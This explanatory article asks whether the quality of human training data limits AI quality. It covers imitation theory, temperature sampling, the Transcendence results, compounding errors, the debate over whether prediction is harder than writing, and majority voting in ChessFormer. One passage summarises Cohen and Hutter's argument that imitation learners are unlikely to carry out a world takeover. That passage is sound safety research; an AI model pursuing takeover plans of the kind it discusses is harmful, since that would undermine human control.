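# Does the quality of human data limit the quality of AI?

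## The claim that an AI can be no better than its human data

Most widely used AI systems learn from things people have made. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns first from books, web pages and computer code, and then from answers and opinions that its developer pays people to supply. Image recognition programs learn from pictures people have captioned, and some robots learn from recordings of a person doing the job. Many people infer from this that such a system can be no better than the people it learned from. This is the human ceiling, the claim that a system's quality cannot exceed a stated level of human quality.

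In everyday talk, people express this claim with an old programmers' phrase, "garbage in, garbage out". According to IBM's *Why AI data quality is the key to AI success*, even a sophisticated model will be unreliable if its training data are flawed, biased or incomplete. Powrie's *Garbage in, garbage out* (2025), in the magazine Physics World, says that the success of AI depends on good data. Fortune's *AI models are choking on junk data* (2026) describes an industry of data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and says that the rush to supply new models with data has produced a glut of material that does not improve them.

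Taken literally, though, "garbage in, garbage out" means only that bad data make a bad system. It doesn't imply any limit on how good a system can get from decent or mixed data, so it supports only part of the claim. Rickard, in *Garbage In, Garbage out?*, doubts that even the literal meaning still holds, because ChatGPT can turn a user's clumsy paragraph into a tidy one. But that example concerns a user's prompt, and the claimed limit concerns the data the model was trained on.

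David Silver and Richard Sutton make a more careful version of the claim. Both work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from scores. Silver was a central figure in building AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitating people is enough to reach a competent level at many things, but that imitation in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. They extend the point to systems that learn from human judges. An expert who marks a proposal before anyone has tried it can reward only what she already appreciates, so relying on such marks usually puts what they call an "impenetrable ceiling" on the system's performance.

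Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the stock example of AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee. The move looked like a blunder to every expert commentator but later proved a key to the win. People grading the moves one at a time might well have rated it badly. The argument now influences public investment. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government investor, has backed the company that Silver founded to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human data.

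Silver and Sutton do not think that AI as such has a human ceiling. They think that AI has one for as long as people supply both the examples and the marks. The everyday version has no such condition attached, and to get from "it learned from us" to "it cannot be better than us" one needs four premises:

1. Training rewards a system for matching what people produce.
2. A system that matches what people produce has only the quality of those people.
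3. Nothing else in the building of the system adds quality.
4. Quality has one scale, and "human level" is a point on it.

The first three imply that the system will be of merely human quality, and the fourth gives "no better than human" a definite meaning. Any one of them can be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own test. Silver and Sutton, for instance, reject the third for any system that learns from the results of its own actions.

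### Predicting the next token

The first premise is a fair description of pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Software cuts human text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model the beginning of a passage. The model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token the human author wrote would get a higher probability in a similar passage. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares the task to autocomplete.

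The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the author wrote, and engineers call the average of these penalties the cross-entropy. Suppose a hundred people have written a sentence beginning "The capital of Australia is", and sixty finished it with Canberra, thirty with Sydney and ten with Melbourne. A model that assigns these cities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.90. A model that assigns 0.9 to Canberra and 0.05 to each of the others is more accurate about Australia, but its average penalty is worse, at about 1.26. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for reproducing its authors' errors as often as they made them, not for being more accurate than its authors.

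An exact imitator is a system that matches those frequencies perfectly, producing each output with the same probability as its sources do. Its sources are the people whose work or answers are in its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove the second premise for this idealised case in *Transcendence*, showing that, under some simplifying assumptions, an exact imitator never scores higher than its best source.

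Prediction alone does not write anything, however. To produce text, the software has to pick a token from the model's probabilities, add it to the passage and ask the model for the next set. This picking is sampling, and it has a setting called temperature, usually written *T*. The software raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new probability of token *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

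At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and the Australian model answers Canberra 60% of the time. At *T* = 2 that falls to about 47%. At *T* = 0.5 the three cities get about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as *T* approaches zero, Canberra's share approaches 100%. Low-temperature sampling means sampling with *T* below 1, so that the model gives its most probable answers more often than it predicts people would.

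The developer or the user sets the temperature after training, and it isn't learned from the hundred writers' answers. So a finished system can depart from exact imitation even if its training went perfectly. This does not always help. If sixty of the hundred had written Sydney, a low temperature would have produced Sydney every time.

### What people supply

People wrote most pretraining text for their own reasons, not to train AI. Other human data were commissioned, and they come in several kinds, which people who make the ceiling claim tend not to distinguish.

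A demonstration is an example of a person doing the task, such as a text, a chess move or a recorded robot motion. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) surveys systems that learn from demonstrations, each of which pairs a situation with the action the expert took in it. If a driver at a crossroads leans 80% towards turning right and does turn right, the learner receives "right" and nothing about the other 20%. According to the survey, imitators are generally not designed to outperform their experts, though some variants try to.

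After pretraining, developers tune a language model on commissioned demonstrations. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes a market in which lawyers write realistic merger paperwork, consultants write template market research, and other specialists turn old documents into polished Word files, with each skill requiring at least hundreds of experts. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that this is still imitation, but of a narrower set of people. He adds that the paid writers behind the models he discusses were mostly not experts, so a model that learns to sound like them could lose some of the specialist knowledge it had picked up from the wider text. The claim that an AI can be no better than its human data is therefore ambiguous even for a single model, because different people produce the data for each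 stage of training.

A label is a judgement about an input, such as that a picture shows a cow or that a scan shows a tumour. A comparison is a judgement about outputs, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must contain, which a person or another model can use to mark answers. A rater is someone who judges outputs instead of producing them.

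The first premise fits demonstrations well, and it fits labels, because the model is trained to match the human verdict itself. It fits comparisons and rubrics badly. Cunningham describes training on ratings as aiming at how people rate answers rather than how they write them. In some fields those may amount to the same thing, but in others a person can tell a good answer from a bad one without being able to write the good one.

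### What "quality" means in the argument

Next-token training does not measure the quality of outputs, so a quality measure has to be defined separately. Such a measure is a rule *r*(*x*, *y*) that scores each output *y* for a given input *x*. Technical papers call it a reward function. A system's overall quality is its average score across the inputs in a test and the outputs it might give to each. If the rule gives 1 for Canberra and 0 for anything else, the exact imitator in the example above averages 0.6 on that question, and the same model at *T* = 0.5 averages about 0.78.

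Zhang and colleagues require only that such a rule score some outputs differently from others for each input. Accuracy, brevity and one particular critic's taste all qualify. This broad definition is convenient for proving theorems, and it also shows how much the fourth premise assumes. People agree on the rule for naming capital cities, but two sensible people may choose different rules for judging a funeral speech. A system can then be above human level on one rule and below it on the other.

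There are also tasks where human opinion settles the answer. Cunningham observes that a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so a computer could not understand English better than English speakers do as a body, although it might well be more consistent than any one of them. The limit on such tasks is true by definition, so it is no evidence of a limit in chess or chemistry. The imitation survey describes a case that points the other way. Some imitators learn from a slow computer program as their expert, and they can then handle problems far larger than that program could manage in practice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis do not count this as outperforming the expert, though a user with a large problem might.

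### Two claims that resemble it

A related claim is that the supply of human text is running out. Elon Musk said in a livestream that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). The research institute Epoch has warned that high-quality human text could run out between 2026 and 2030, according to *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* in the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제. Silver and Sutton make this claim in the same paragraph as the claim that human data limits how good AI can get, which is perhaps one reason readers merge the two.

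The quality limit and the data shortage are logically independent. Zhang and colleagues give their imaginary learner infinite data, and the limit on exact imitation still holds, so more text of the same sort would not lift it. A shortage, meanwhile, could stall progress well below human level or well above it. The remedies differ as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how developers can have a model generate large numbers of maths problems, keep only those whose answers check out, and train on them. This adds data. If it also adds quality, that quality must come from the checking, and then the third premise is doubtful whether or not human text is scarce.

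The other related claim is that models inherit social bias. Bowman says that after pretraining alone, a model's expressed values and implicit biases do mirror its training text, but that developers have a good deal of control over this in later training. In some cases, including more examples of unwanted behaviour in the pretraining text even made it easier to train a model to avoid that behaviour afterwards, which is evidence against "garbage in, garbage out". But whether a model is biased is a separate question from whether human data limits its ability. A hiring program could in principle choose better staff than any manager it learned from and still turn away qualified women more often than qualified men. Similarly, training a chatbot not to use slurs doesn't in itself make it better at algebra.

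Human data can limit an AI when all the people who produced it share an error. Silver and Sutton imagine a system that learned to reason from people of 5,000 years ago and so explains a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects. Copying those people cannot correct the mistake, because none of them knew better. This supports the claim that an AI can be no better than its human data, though the argument has little to do with prejudice.

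### An early denial

In April 2023, Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote that human performance on a task "isn't an upper bound" on what a language model can do. He presented this view as reasonably widely shared among the people who build the models, but said only that models can "at least potentially" outperform people on many tasks.

His first is that models train on far more text than any person sees, which gives them more to memorise and perhaps to combine. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even ten trillion would be 50,000 times the human figure. The extra text could undermine the second premise if it is varied, so that different people contribute different knowledge and the model can put it together. Volume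 alone does not, since a model learns nothing from a million copies of one mediocre essay that it could not learn from the first. The podcast's essay concludes from the same numbers that models need vastly more examples than a person does to become competent at anything, so some of the extra text only makes up for this slower learning.

Bowman's second reason counts against the third premise. Developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning, which teaches it to produce responses that people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate one.

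He could offer only modest evidence in 2023. Language models already appeared to be much better than people at predicting the next word of a text, but a program could predict every word a bad novelist writes and still produce only bad novels. He also cited work more relevant to the dispute, in which people taught models to do some simple tasks more accurately than the people themselves could. Cunningham, writing six months later, had found surprisingly little discussion of the question elsewhere and thought the evidence was unclear. Many tests treated human answers as correct, so they could not show when a model had surpassed them.

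Bowman treats training on people's judgements as a way past human performance, while Silver and Sutton treat it as a ceiling. Both could be right, because Bowman is comparing the model with people who do the task, and Silver and Sutton are comparing it with what a judge can appreciate. A rater may reliably pick out a summary better than any she could write, and still give a low score to AlphaGo's 37th move.

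## Four human levels, and what exact imitation can reach

"No better than humans" can mean no better than a typical person, the best person, or a group that pools its answers. Cunningham makes the phrase precise with four standards. He uses questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the ground at a point on a map. In the formulas below, *a* is the correct answer to a question, *â*ᵢ is person *i*'s answer, *m* is the number of people, and E means the average over all questions in a test. The formulas square each error, so answers that are too high or too low by the same amount count equally, and large errors count for much more than small ones.

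- The average person's error is (1/*m*) Σᵢ E[(*a* − *â*ᵢ)²]. Mark each person over the whole test, then average the marks.
- The averaged answer's error is E[(*a* − (1/*m*) Σᵢ *â*ᵢ)²]. Average everyone's answers to each question, then mark the result as if one person had given it.
- The best individual's error is minᵢ E[(*a* − *â*ᵢ)²]. This is the lowest mark for error that any one person gets over the whole test.
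- The error of the best person on each question is E[minᵢ (*a* − *â*ᵢ)²]. Take the closest answer to each question, whoever gave it.

An AI meets a standard if its own mean squared error is no larger. Cunningham calls an AI that does so superhuman in a weak, medium, strong or super-strong sense, in the order of the list. (His page prints the last formula with the minimum inside the square, which would select whoever guessed highest. The version here follows his description of it.)

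Suppose three people answer two questions. A's errors are +2 and −4, B's are −4 and +1, and C's are +5 and +6, where plus means too high. Their mean squared errors are 10, 8.5 and 30.5, so the average person's is 16.3 and B is the best individual. A was closest on the first question and B on the second, so the best person on each question has a mean squared error of 2.5. The three errors on each question add up to 3, so the averaged answer is 1 too high on both questions and its mean squared error is 1.

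Now suppose that all three people also share a misconception that adds 3 to every answer.

| Standard | Error with the original answers | Error after adding 3 to every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 16.3 | 31.3 |
| Averaged answer | 1 | 16 |
| Best individual | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Best person on each question | 2.5 | 1 |

With the original answers, the averaged answer easily beats B. With the shared misconception, it loses to B, whose errors are now −1 and +4. Averaging cancels errors on opposite sides of the truth, but not an error that everyone makes. This is why Cunningham says that nobody can say in general whether the averaged answer or the best individual is better.

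Some comparisons always hold. The averaged answer is never worse than the average person, and the gap between them is the spread of people's answers, which is 15.3 in both columns. The best individual is also never worse than the average person. Over the whole test, no individual can beat a standard that takes the best person's answer to each question, because that standard could have used the same individual's answers throughout.

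Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily meet the other three standards, but that beating the best person on each question would take something more, such as combining people's knowledge to answer a question none of them could. The example shows that plain averaging is sometimes enough. With the original answers, its error is 1, against 2.5 for the best person on each question. This is possible because an average can be a number that nobody gave. Answers such as Canberra and Sydney can't be averaged, and on questions of that kind a system that repeats one of the answers people gave can't do better than whoever was right.

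The best person on each question is also an odd human level, because there may be no one who performs at it. If a thousand people guess the height of a hill, one of them will probably come very close by luck, and someone else will on the next hill. A group could match this level only if it knew whose answer to trust each time. The number of questions also matters, because on a test with only one question, this level is the same as the best individual's.

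### Exact imitation scores the average of its sources

An exact imitator of A, B and C would give each person's answer a third of the time, so its expected squared error is 16.3, the average of their individual squared errors. It doesn't benefit from their errors cancelling, because it gives one person's answer at a time, not the mean of all three.

The same reasoning holds in general, and Zhang and colleagues use it to prove their Proposition 1, that an exact imitator never beats its best source. They call beating every source "transcendence", which amounts to beating Cunningham's "best individual". The proof has four steps.

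1. There are *k* sources. For an input *x*, source *i* produces output *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). A source picked at random, with equal chances, answers each training input. Output *y* therefore turns up in the data with probability *f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).
2. As with the Australian capital, minimising the cross-entropy makes the model match these frequencies, so the trained model is *f̄*.
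3. The score of any system *f* on an input is Σ_y *f*(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *y*), and its overall score *R*(*f*) is the average of this over the test inputs. Putting *f̄* in place of *f* gives *R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ).
4. The mean of several numbers cannot be greater than the largest of them, so at least one source scores as high as the model or higher.

If three sources write "Canberra" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the imitator writes it with a probability of 0.6, their average, so it does better than the worst source but worse than the best. It can equal the best only when all the sources are equally good, for instance when there is only one. The proof holds for any quality measure and any number of sources.

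For this result, Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities, so its imitation is exact. They also assume that every possible input can occur in training, that all the sources face the same inputs, and that each source is equally likely to answer any of them. The last assumption doesn't hold for real text, because people mostly write about what they know, and Zhang and colleagues note that unequal sampling might make transcendence possible. The result also depends on sampling from the model's probabilities without adjusting them. In their chess experiments, models surpassed the best players in the training data only at low temperatures.

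Finally, the proposition requires each output to have its own score. Imagine a safe with two dials. Ann always sets the left dial correctly and the right one wrongly, and Ben does the reverse, so neither ever opens the safe. A robot that chooses at random whether to copy Ann or Ben, separately for each dial, will open it a quarter of the time, but a robot that copies whole attempts never will, as the proposition implies. An exact imitator of text is like the second robot. It bases each prediction on everything earlier in the passage, so it reproduces whole passages with the right frequencies, and the proposition applies if we count each passage as a single output.

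### Small mistakes in long tasks

Real systems do not imitate exactly, and in long tasks a small inaccuracy can make them perform far worse than their sources. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, uses only an expert's demonstrations. A good driver's demonstrations nearly all show a car in the middle of its lane. If the system steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the verge, it has few examples of what to do there. Its next decision is therefore likely to be worse, and that decision takes it somewhere even less familiar. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives this explanation of why errors compound.

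In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports their finding that if a task has *H* steps and the learner has a probability ε of guessing the expert's action wrongly in any situation, the learner's score falls short of the expert's by at most about εH², and never by more than *H*.

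The square comes from adding up the expected loss from a first mistake at each step. Suppose each step is worth one point. The chance that the learner makes its first mistake at step *t* is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, and it loses that point and all the later ones, a total of *H* − *t* + 1 points. Summing ε(*H* − *t* + 1) over all the steps gives ε*H*(*H* + 1)/2, or roughly half of ε*H*².

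For example, a learner that goes wrong once in a thousand steps and can never recover loses about 5 points on average in a 100-step task and about 370 in a 1,000-step task. Making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 75 times as large. If the learner could recover immediately after every mistake, it would lose only 0.1 points in the short task and 1 point in the long one.

Most tasks lie somewhere between those cases. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) says that Ross and Bagnell showed their bound to be the best possible for behaviour cloning. That means only that some tasks are as bad as the formula allows. A novelist who chooses a weak adjective on page 2 can still write a good page 3. The bound also counts every departure from the expert as an error, even though the learner's action is sometimes just as good or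 better.

One remedy is to let the learner act, and then have the expert say what she would have done in the situations it reached. *RLIF* (2023) says that with this method, called DAgger, the loss grows in proportion to the task's length rather than to its square. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds, however, that in the worst case such a method can't improve on behaviour cloning. Presumably the expert's advice helps when the learner can still recover, as when a car drifts towards the verge, but not when it can't, as when the car has gone off a cliff.

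Language models perform long tasks of this kind, since each prediction builds on the tokens already sampled. If a model drops a minus sign partway through a proof, it has to continue from the mistake, and the textbooks it learned from contain few proofs with mistakes. Cunningham notes that people have used compounding errors to explain weaknesses in model-generated text. His argument that imitators can beat people covers only single answers. Some human text does show recovery, as when someone on a maths forum spots a slip and corrects it, so a language model isn't quite in the position of the learner that has only seen the middle of the lane.

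Compounding errors are a reason to expect an imitator to do worse than its sources in long tasks. They don't establish a human ceiling, because the loss shrinks towards zero as ε does. In that limit the imitation is exact, and the imitator gets the average score given by Proposition 1.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues that language models such as GPTs, the family behind ChatGPT, can still learn more from human text once they are as clever as the people who wrote it. Many people assume they can't, because they think of training as copying. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and then to say whether that task could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any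 of it had.

Yudkowsky thinks it clearly doesn't, and his simplest example is a list of numbers. Suppose each line of a web page gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A predictor sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. That takes a few minutes by hand. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody has a practical way to factor the product, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage it either. He argues that predicting a text can therefore take more skill than writing it.

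More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Researchers writing a paper's results section only have to report what happened in their experiment, while a model that has read the methods section has to predict it. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Someone who misremembers a date just writes down the wrong one, but predicting which wrong date they will write requires knowing a good deal about them.

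From this, Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human, which he calls "naked mathematical truth", and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. People replying to his post mostly accept the examples but dispute the conclusion.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human judgements, agreed that a good enough predictor would be much smarter than a person. But he thought it meant little to call the task harder when models are nowhere near doing it perfectly. He compared it to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who wins a third of the time has shown no skill, because random moves would do as well. Similarly, a model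 can become good at predicting most text without factoring a large number.

Christiano also asked where a model's useful ability comes from. One could compare two ways of using a model to forecast the outcome of a news story: having it predict the outcome directly, or having it predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the reasoning helps, some of the model's ability comes from copying people's steps, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He expected each method to be better in some ways, and thought AI would transform the world well before models predicted so well that copying people's steps no longer helped.

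Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, denied that the task is harder than being human. Part of what human brains do is predict sensory input, he said, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting all the text on the internet. A physicist at a particle collider, for example, has to predict readings that depend on enormous numbers of collisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison using predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Kulveit thought people differ from GPTs in the data they have to predict, how they are built, and how they use limited resources.

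Limited resources also count against one of Yudkowsky's examples. Kulveit argued that a model would waste capacity by trying to predict people's random errors. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it. If a schoolboy always forgets to carry the one, the simplest way to predict his sums is to do them without carrying. A model that did this would predict his answers very well without needing to be able to add correctly.

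A commenter called titotal illustrated the objection with chess. A future GPT trained on every game between humans, and no computer games, would have to understand chess brilliantly to predict the world champion's moves. But it would learn to play as humans do, and Stockfish, a chess engine built to win, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when someone starts its game with a line saying that White wins. Titotal then allowed that a future GPT might beat the best human this way, though still by matching patterns in human games.

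Reviewers who later returned to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* still disagreed about the phrase "harder than being an actual human". Its defenders took it to mean only that training continues to reward better prediction after a model reaches human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. This claim is weaker than the wording suggests, and Christiano and Kulveit had accepted it from the start. One reviewer added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text.

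### What a predictor can work out, and what it writes

Proposition 1 is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because the proposition is about the quality of a system's outputs and the argument is about what the system has to work out to make its predictions. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you so well that she can play you, mistakes included. Her performance has as many errors as you make, even if she is less error-prone herself, and a better actress would reproduce your mistakes more reliably. The exact imitator in the Australian example likewise writes "Sydney" 30% of the time, even if it can tell which writers got the capital wrong.

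Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use this difference to argue that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to wipe them out. Suppose such a system writes a story in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world. The machine's plan will succeed in the story, but it will be one that a human author could invent, and no human author can invent one that would work in reality. They add that predicting people requires only human planning, which is "a bit lazy", and not the best planning possible. Their argument assumes that the system's output resembles what people write, and it does not cover a system that developers have further trained for results.

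The list of primes complicates this. Given a 600-digit product, an exact imitator would complete the line with the correct factors, which no person could do on request. This does not contradict Proposition 1, which compares the model with what the author wrote, not with what a person could do given only the product. The author knew the factors before she wrote the product. So "no better than what people wrote" is a looser limit than "no better than people would do if given the same prompt". No real model is likely to factor such numbers by predicting text, but the same reasoning applies to an essay that took its author a week. A system that wrote an equally good essay in a minute would have done something the author could not, even though its essay was no better.

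The kind of human text a prompt resembles can therefore matter a great deal. Cunningham gives two prompts for a model that has learned to predict text containing many astronomical records: the question "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and the unfinished sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". People answer the question with their own forecasts, so a good predictor will give the forecast they would, including any mistake in their theory of how planets move. But someone who completes the second prompt has looked at the sky, so to predict that text well, the model has to predict where Venus will actually be. If it has found a regularity in the records that astronomers have missed, its two answers will differ, and its answer to the second prompt will be better.

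The case is hypothetical. Astronomers already calculate the position of Venus very accurately, and in 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model outdoing people by finding a pattern this way. He also points out that asking such a model about the pattern directly would not help, because it would imitate a scientist's answer that there is no known pattern. Someone could still find the pattern by asking the model to predict one observation after another and plotting the results.

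## Averaging out individual errors

An exact imitator gets only the average score of its sources, but a system that always gives their most common answer can do better. The Marquis de Condorcet showed why in 1785 with his jury theorem, which concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If all jury members have the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. Errors are independent if one member's being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.

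### The arithmetic of majorities

If three people are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. List and Goodin (2001) give the figures for larger groups in *Epistemic Democracy*. The last column below gives the figures for groups whose members are each right only 40% of the time.

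| Members | Majority right, if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Adding two people to the group of three shows why size matters. They can change the result only if the first three split two to one. In the 60% case, the three split two to one for the wrong answer 28.8% of the time, and both newcomers then vote correctly 36% of the time, which adds 10.4 percentage points to the majority's accuracy. The three split two to one for the right answer 43.2% of the time, and both newcomers then vote wrongly 16% of the time, which subtracts 6.9 points. The majority's accuracy therefore rises by 3.5 points, to 68.3%. When members are more often wrong than right, the loss is bigger than the gain, and every extra pair makes the group less accurate.

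The theorem also requires members of equal ability. If one member is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is better than their average of 70%, but the group would do better to let the best member decide.

With more than two possible answers, a group can choose correctly even if each member is usually wrong. List and Goodin prove that the correct answer is the most likely to get the most votes as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single answer. Suppose there are five options, and each voter has a 30% chance of picking the right one, a 20% chance of picking each of three wrong ones, and a 10% chance of picking the last. The right answer gets the most votes 36% of the time with 11 voters, 81% with 101 and 98% with 301. Accuracy rises much more slowly as voters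 are added if each voter is only slightly more likely to choose the right answer than a wrong one. When voters choose between two answers and each is right 51% of the time, the majority of 1,001 voters is right only 74% of the time.

### Low temperature as a vote

If a model has learned how often people give each answer, its most probable answer is the one that would win a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain how a model trained only to imitate people can outperform each of them when its most probable answer is always chosen.

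Temperatures between 0 and 1 have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose 40% of people give the right answer to a question, and three wrong answers get 20% each. At *T* = 1 the model is right 40% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so the right answer gets 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. At *T* = 0.25 it gets 84%, and its share approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero. Squaring gives the same result as asking two people at random and using their answer only if they agree. They agree on the right answer 16% of the time and on a wrong one 12% of the time, so when they agree they are right 57% of the time.

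Now suppose people share a mistake, so that 45% give the same wrong answer, 40% give the right one and 15% give something else. At *T* = 0.5 the model is right 41.6% of the time, slightly more often than at *T* = 1, because the least popular answer loses most of its share. At *T* = 0.25 accuracy falls to 38.1%. As *T* approaches zero, accuracy does too, because the low temperature that removed scattered errors also makes the model give the most common answer nearly every time, and here that answer is wrong.

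Zhang and colleagues state the general condition in their Proposition 2. If a system would beat the best source on average by always giving its most probable output, it would also do so at every sufficiently low temperature. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee. The proof is that the system's outputs approach the most probable ones as the temperature falls, so its average score approaches the score it would get by always giving them.

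The percentages above use the ordinary formula for temperature. Zhang and colleagues give a different one, in which each output's share is proportional to exp(*p*/*T*). Taken literally, their formula would change the model's probabilities even at *T* = 1. If one answer had a probability of 40% and three others had 20% each, it would lower the 40% to 29%. With either formula, the most probable output's share approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero, so the proposition still holds.

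### Outdoing a single inconsistent person

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat even a single source who usually chooses the best output but sometimes picks one at random. For example, a chess player with ten possible moves might play the best one half the time and otherwise pick any of the ten at random. She would then play the best move 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 55% of the time at temperature *T* = 1, 93% at *T* = 0.5, and almost always at lower temperatures. Cunningham makes the same point about people who answer a question differently on different days, an effect he calls the "crowd within". But if the chess player always made the same mistake in the same position, the model would make it too.

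Psychologists found something similar long before language models. Suppose a clinician rates how ill each patient is from a few test scores. A researcher can fit a linear model to these ratings, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researcher uses no data on how ill the patients really were, so the model only imitates the clinician. Yet in 1970 and 1971, Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes reported that such a model can be more accurate than the person it imitates.

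If the clinician's rating is the weighted sum plus random variation ε, caused by tiredness or the order of the patients, for example, then

average squared error of the clinician = average squared error of the model + variance of ε

The model keeps the clinician's way of weighing the scores, including any bias in it, and drops the variation. This works only if the variation is random. If a clinician departs from her usual formula because she noticed that a patient misread the questions, she is using information the model lacks and may well do better on that case.

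Cunningham mentions related research, going back to the 1950s, in which linear models using a few cues made better clinical judgements than experts. He takes this as a sign that computers can start from better assumptions than people do, not that they average out errors. The research is also less direct evidence about imitation, since a linear model can learn from patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' judgements.

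### ChessFormer

Chess makes it easy to test whether a model can outperform the people it imitates, because players have ratings. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion human games from the website Lichess, played between January and October 2023. They trained several small language models, called ChessFormers, to predict the text of the games one character at a time. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the ratings, the rules or any view of the board, so the models had to infer where the pieces were from the list of moves.

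Each model then played 100 games against the Stockfish engine at each of three strength levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. To estimate Stockfish's Lichess rating at each level, Zhang and colleagues had it play several hundred games against Maia, an earlier set of bots that also learned by imitating people. Each Maia bot learned from players in a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200. The estimated ratings for the three Stockfish levels were about 1550, 1840 and 2140.

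Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first model was therefore rated up to 500 points above every player it learned from, and the second about 200 points above. Some players are better than their current rating, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the first, which exact imitation could not have produced.

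The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. They say a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not just random blunders. Presumably a 2000-rated player knows things about chess that few players below 1500 know, and a vote among players who lack that knowledge can't supply it.

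To check this, they looked at positions with more than 100 recorded moves and measured how evenly players had spread their choices over the legal moves. Players made less varied choices in the datasets with higher caps, as the explanation predicts. But there were only three datasets, and the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 also finished at about the same rating, so perhaps 1500 is about the highest rating a model of this size can reach without seeing the board.

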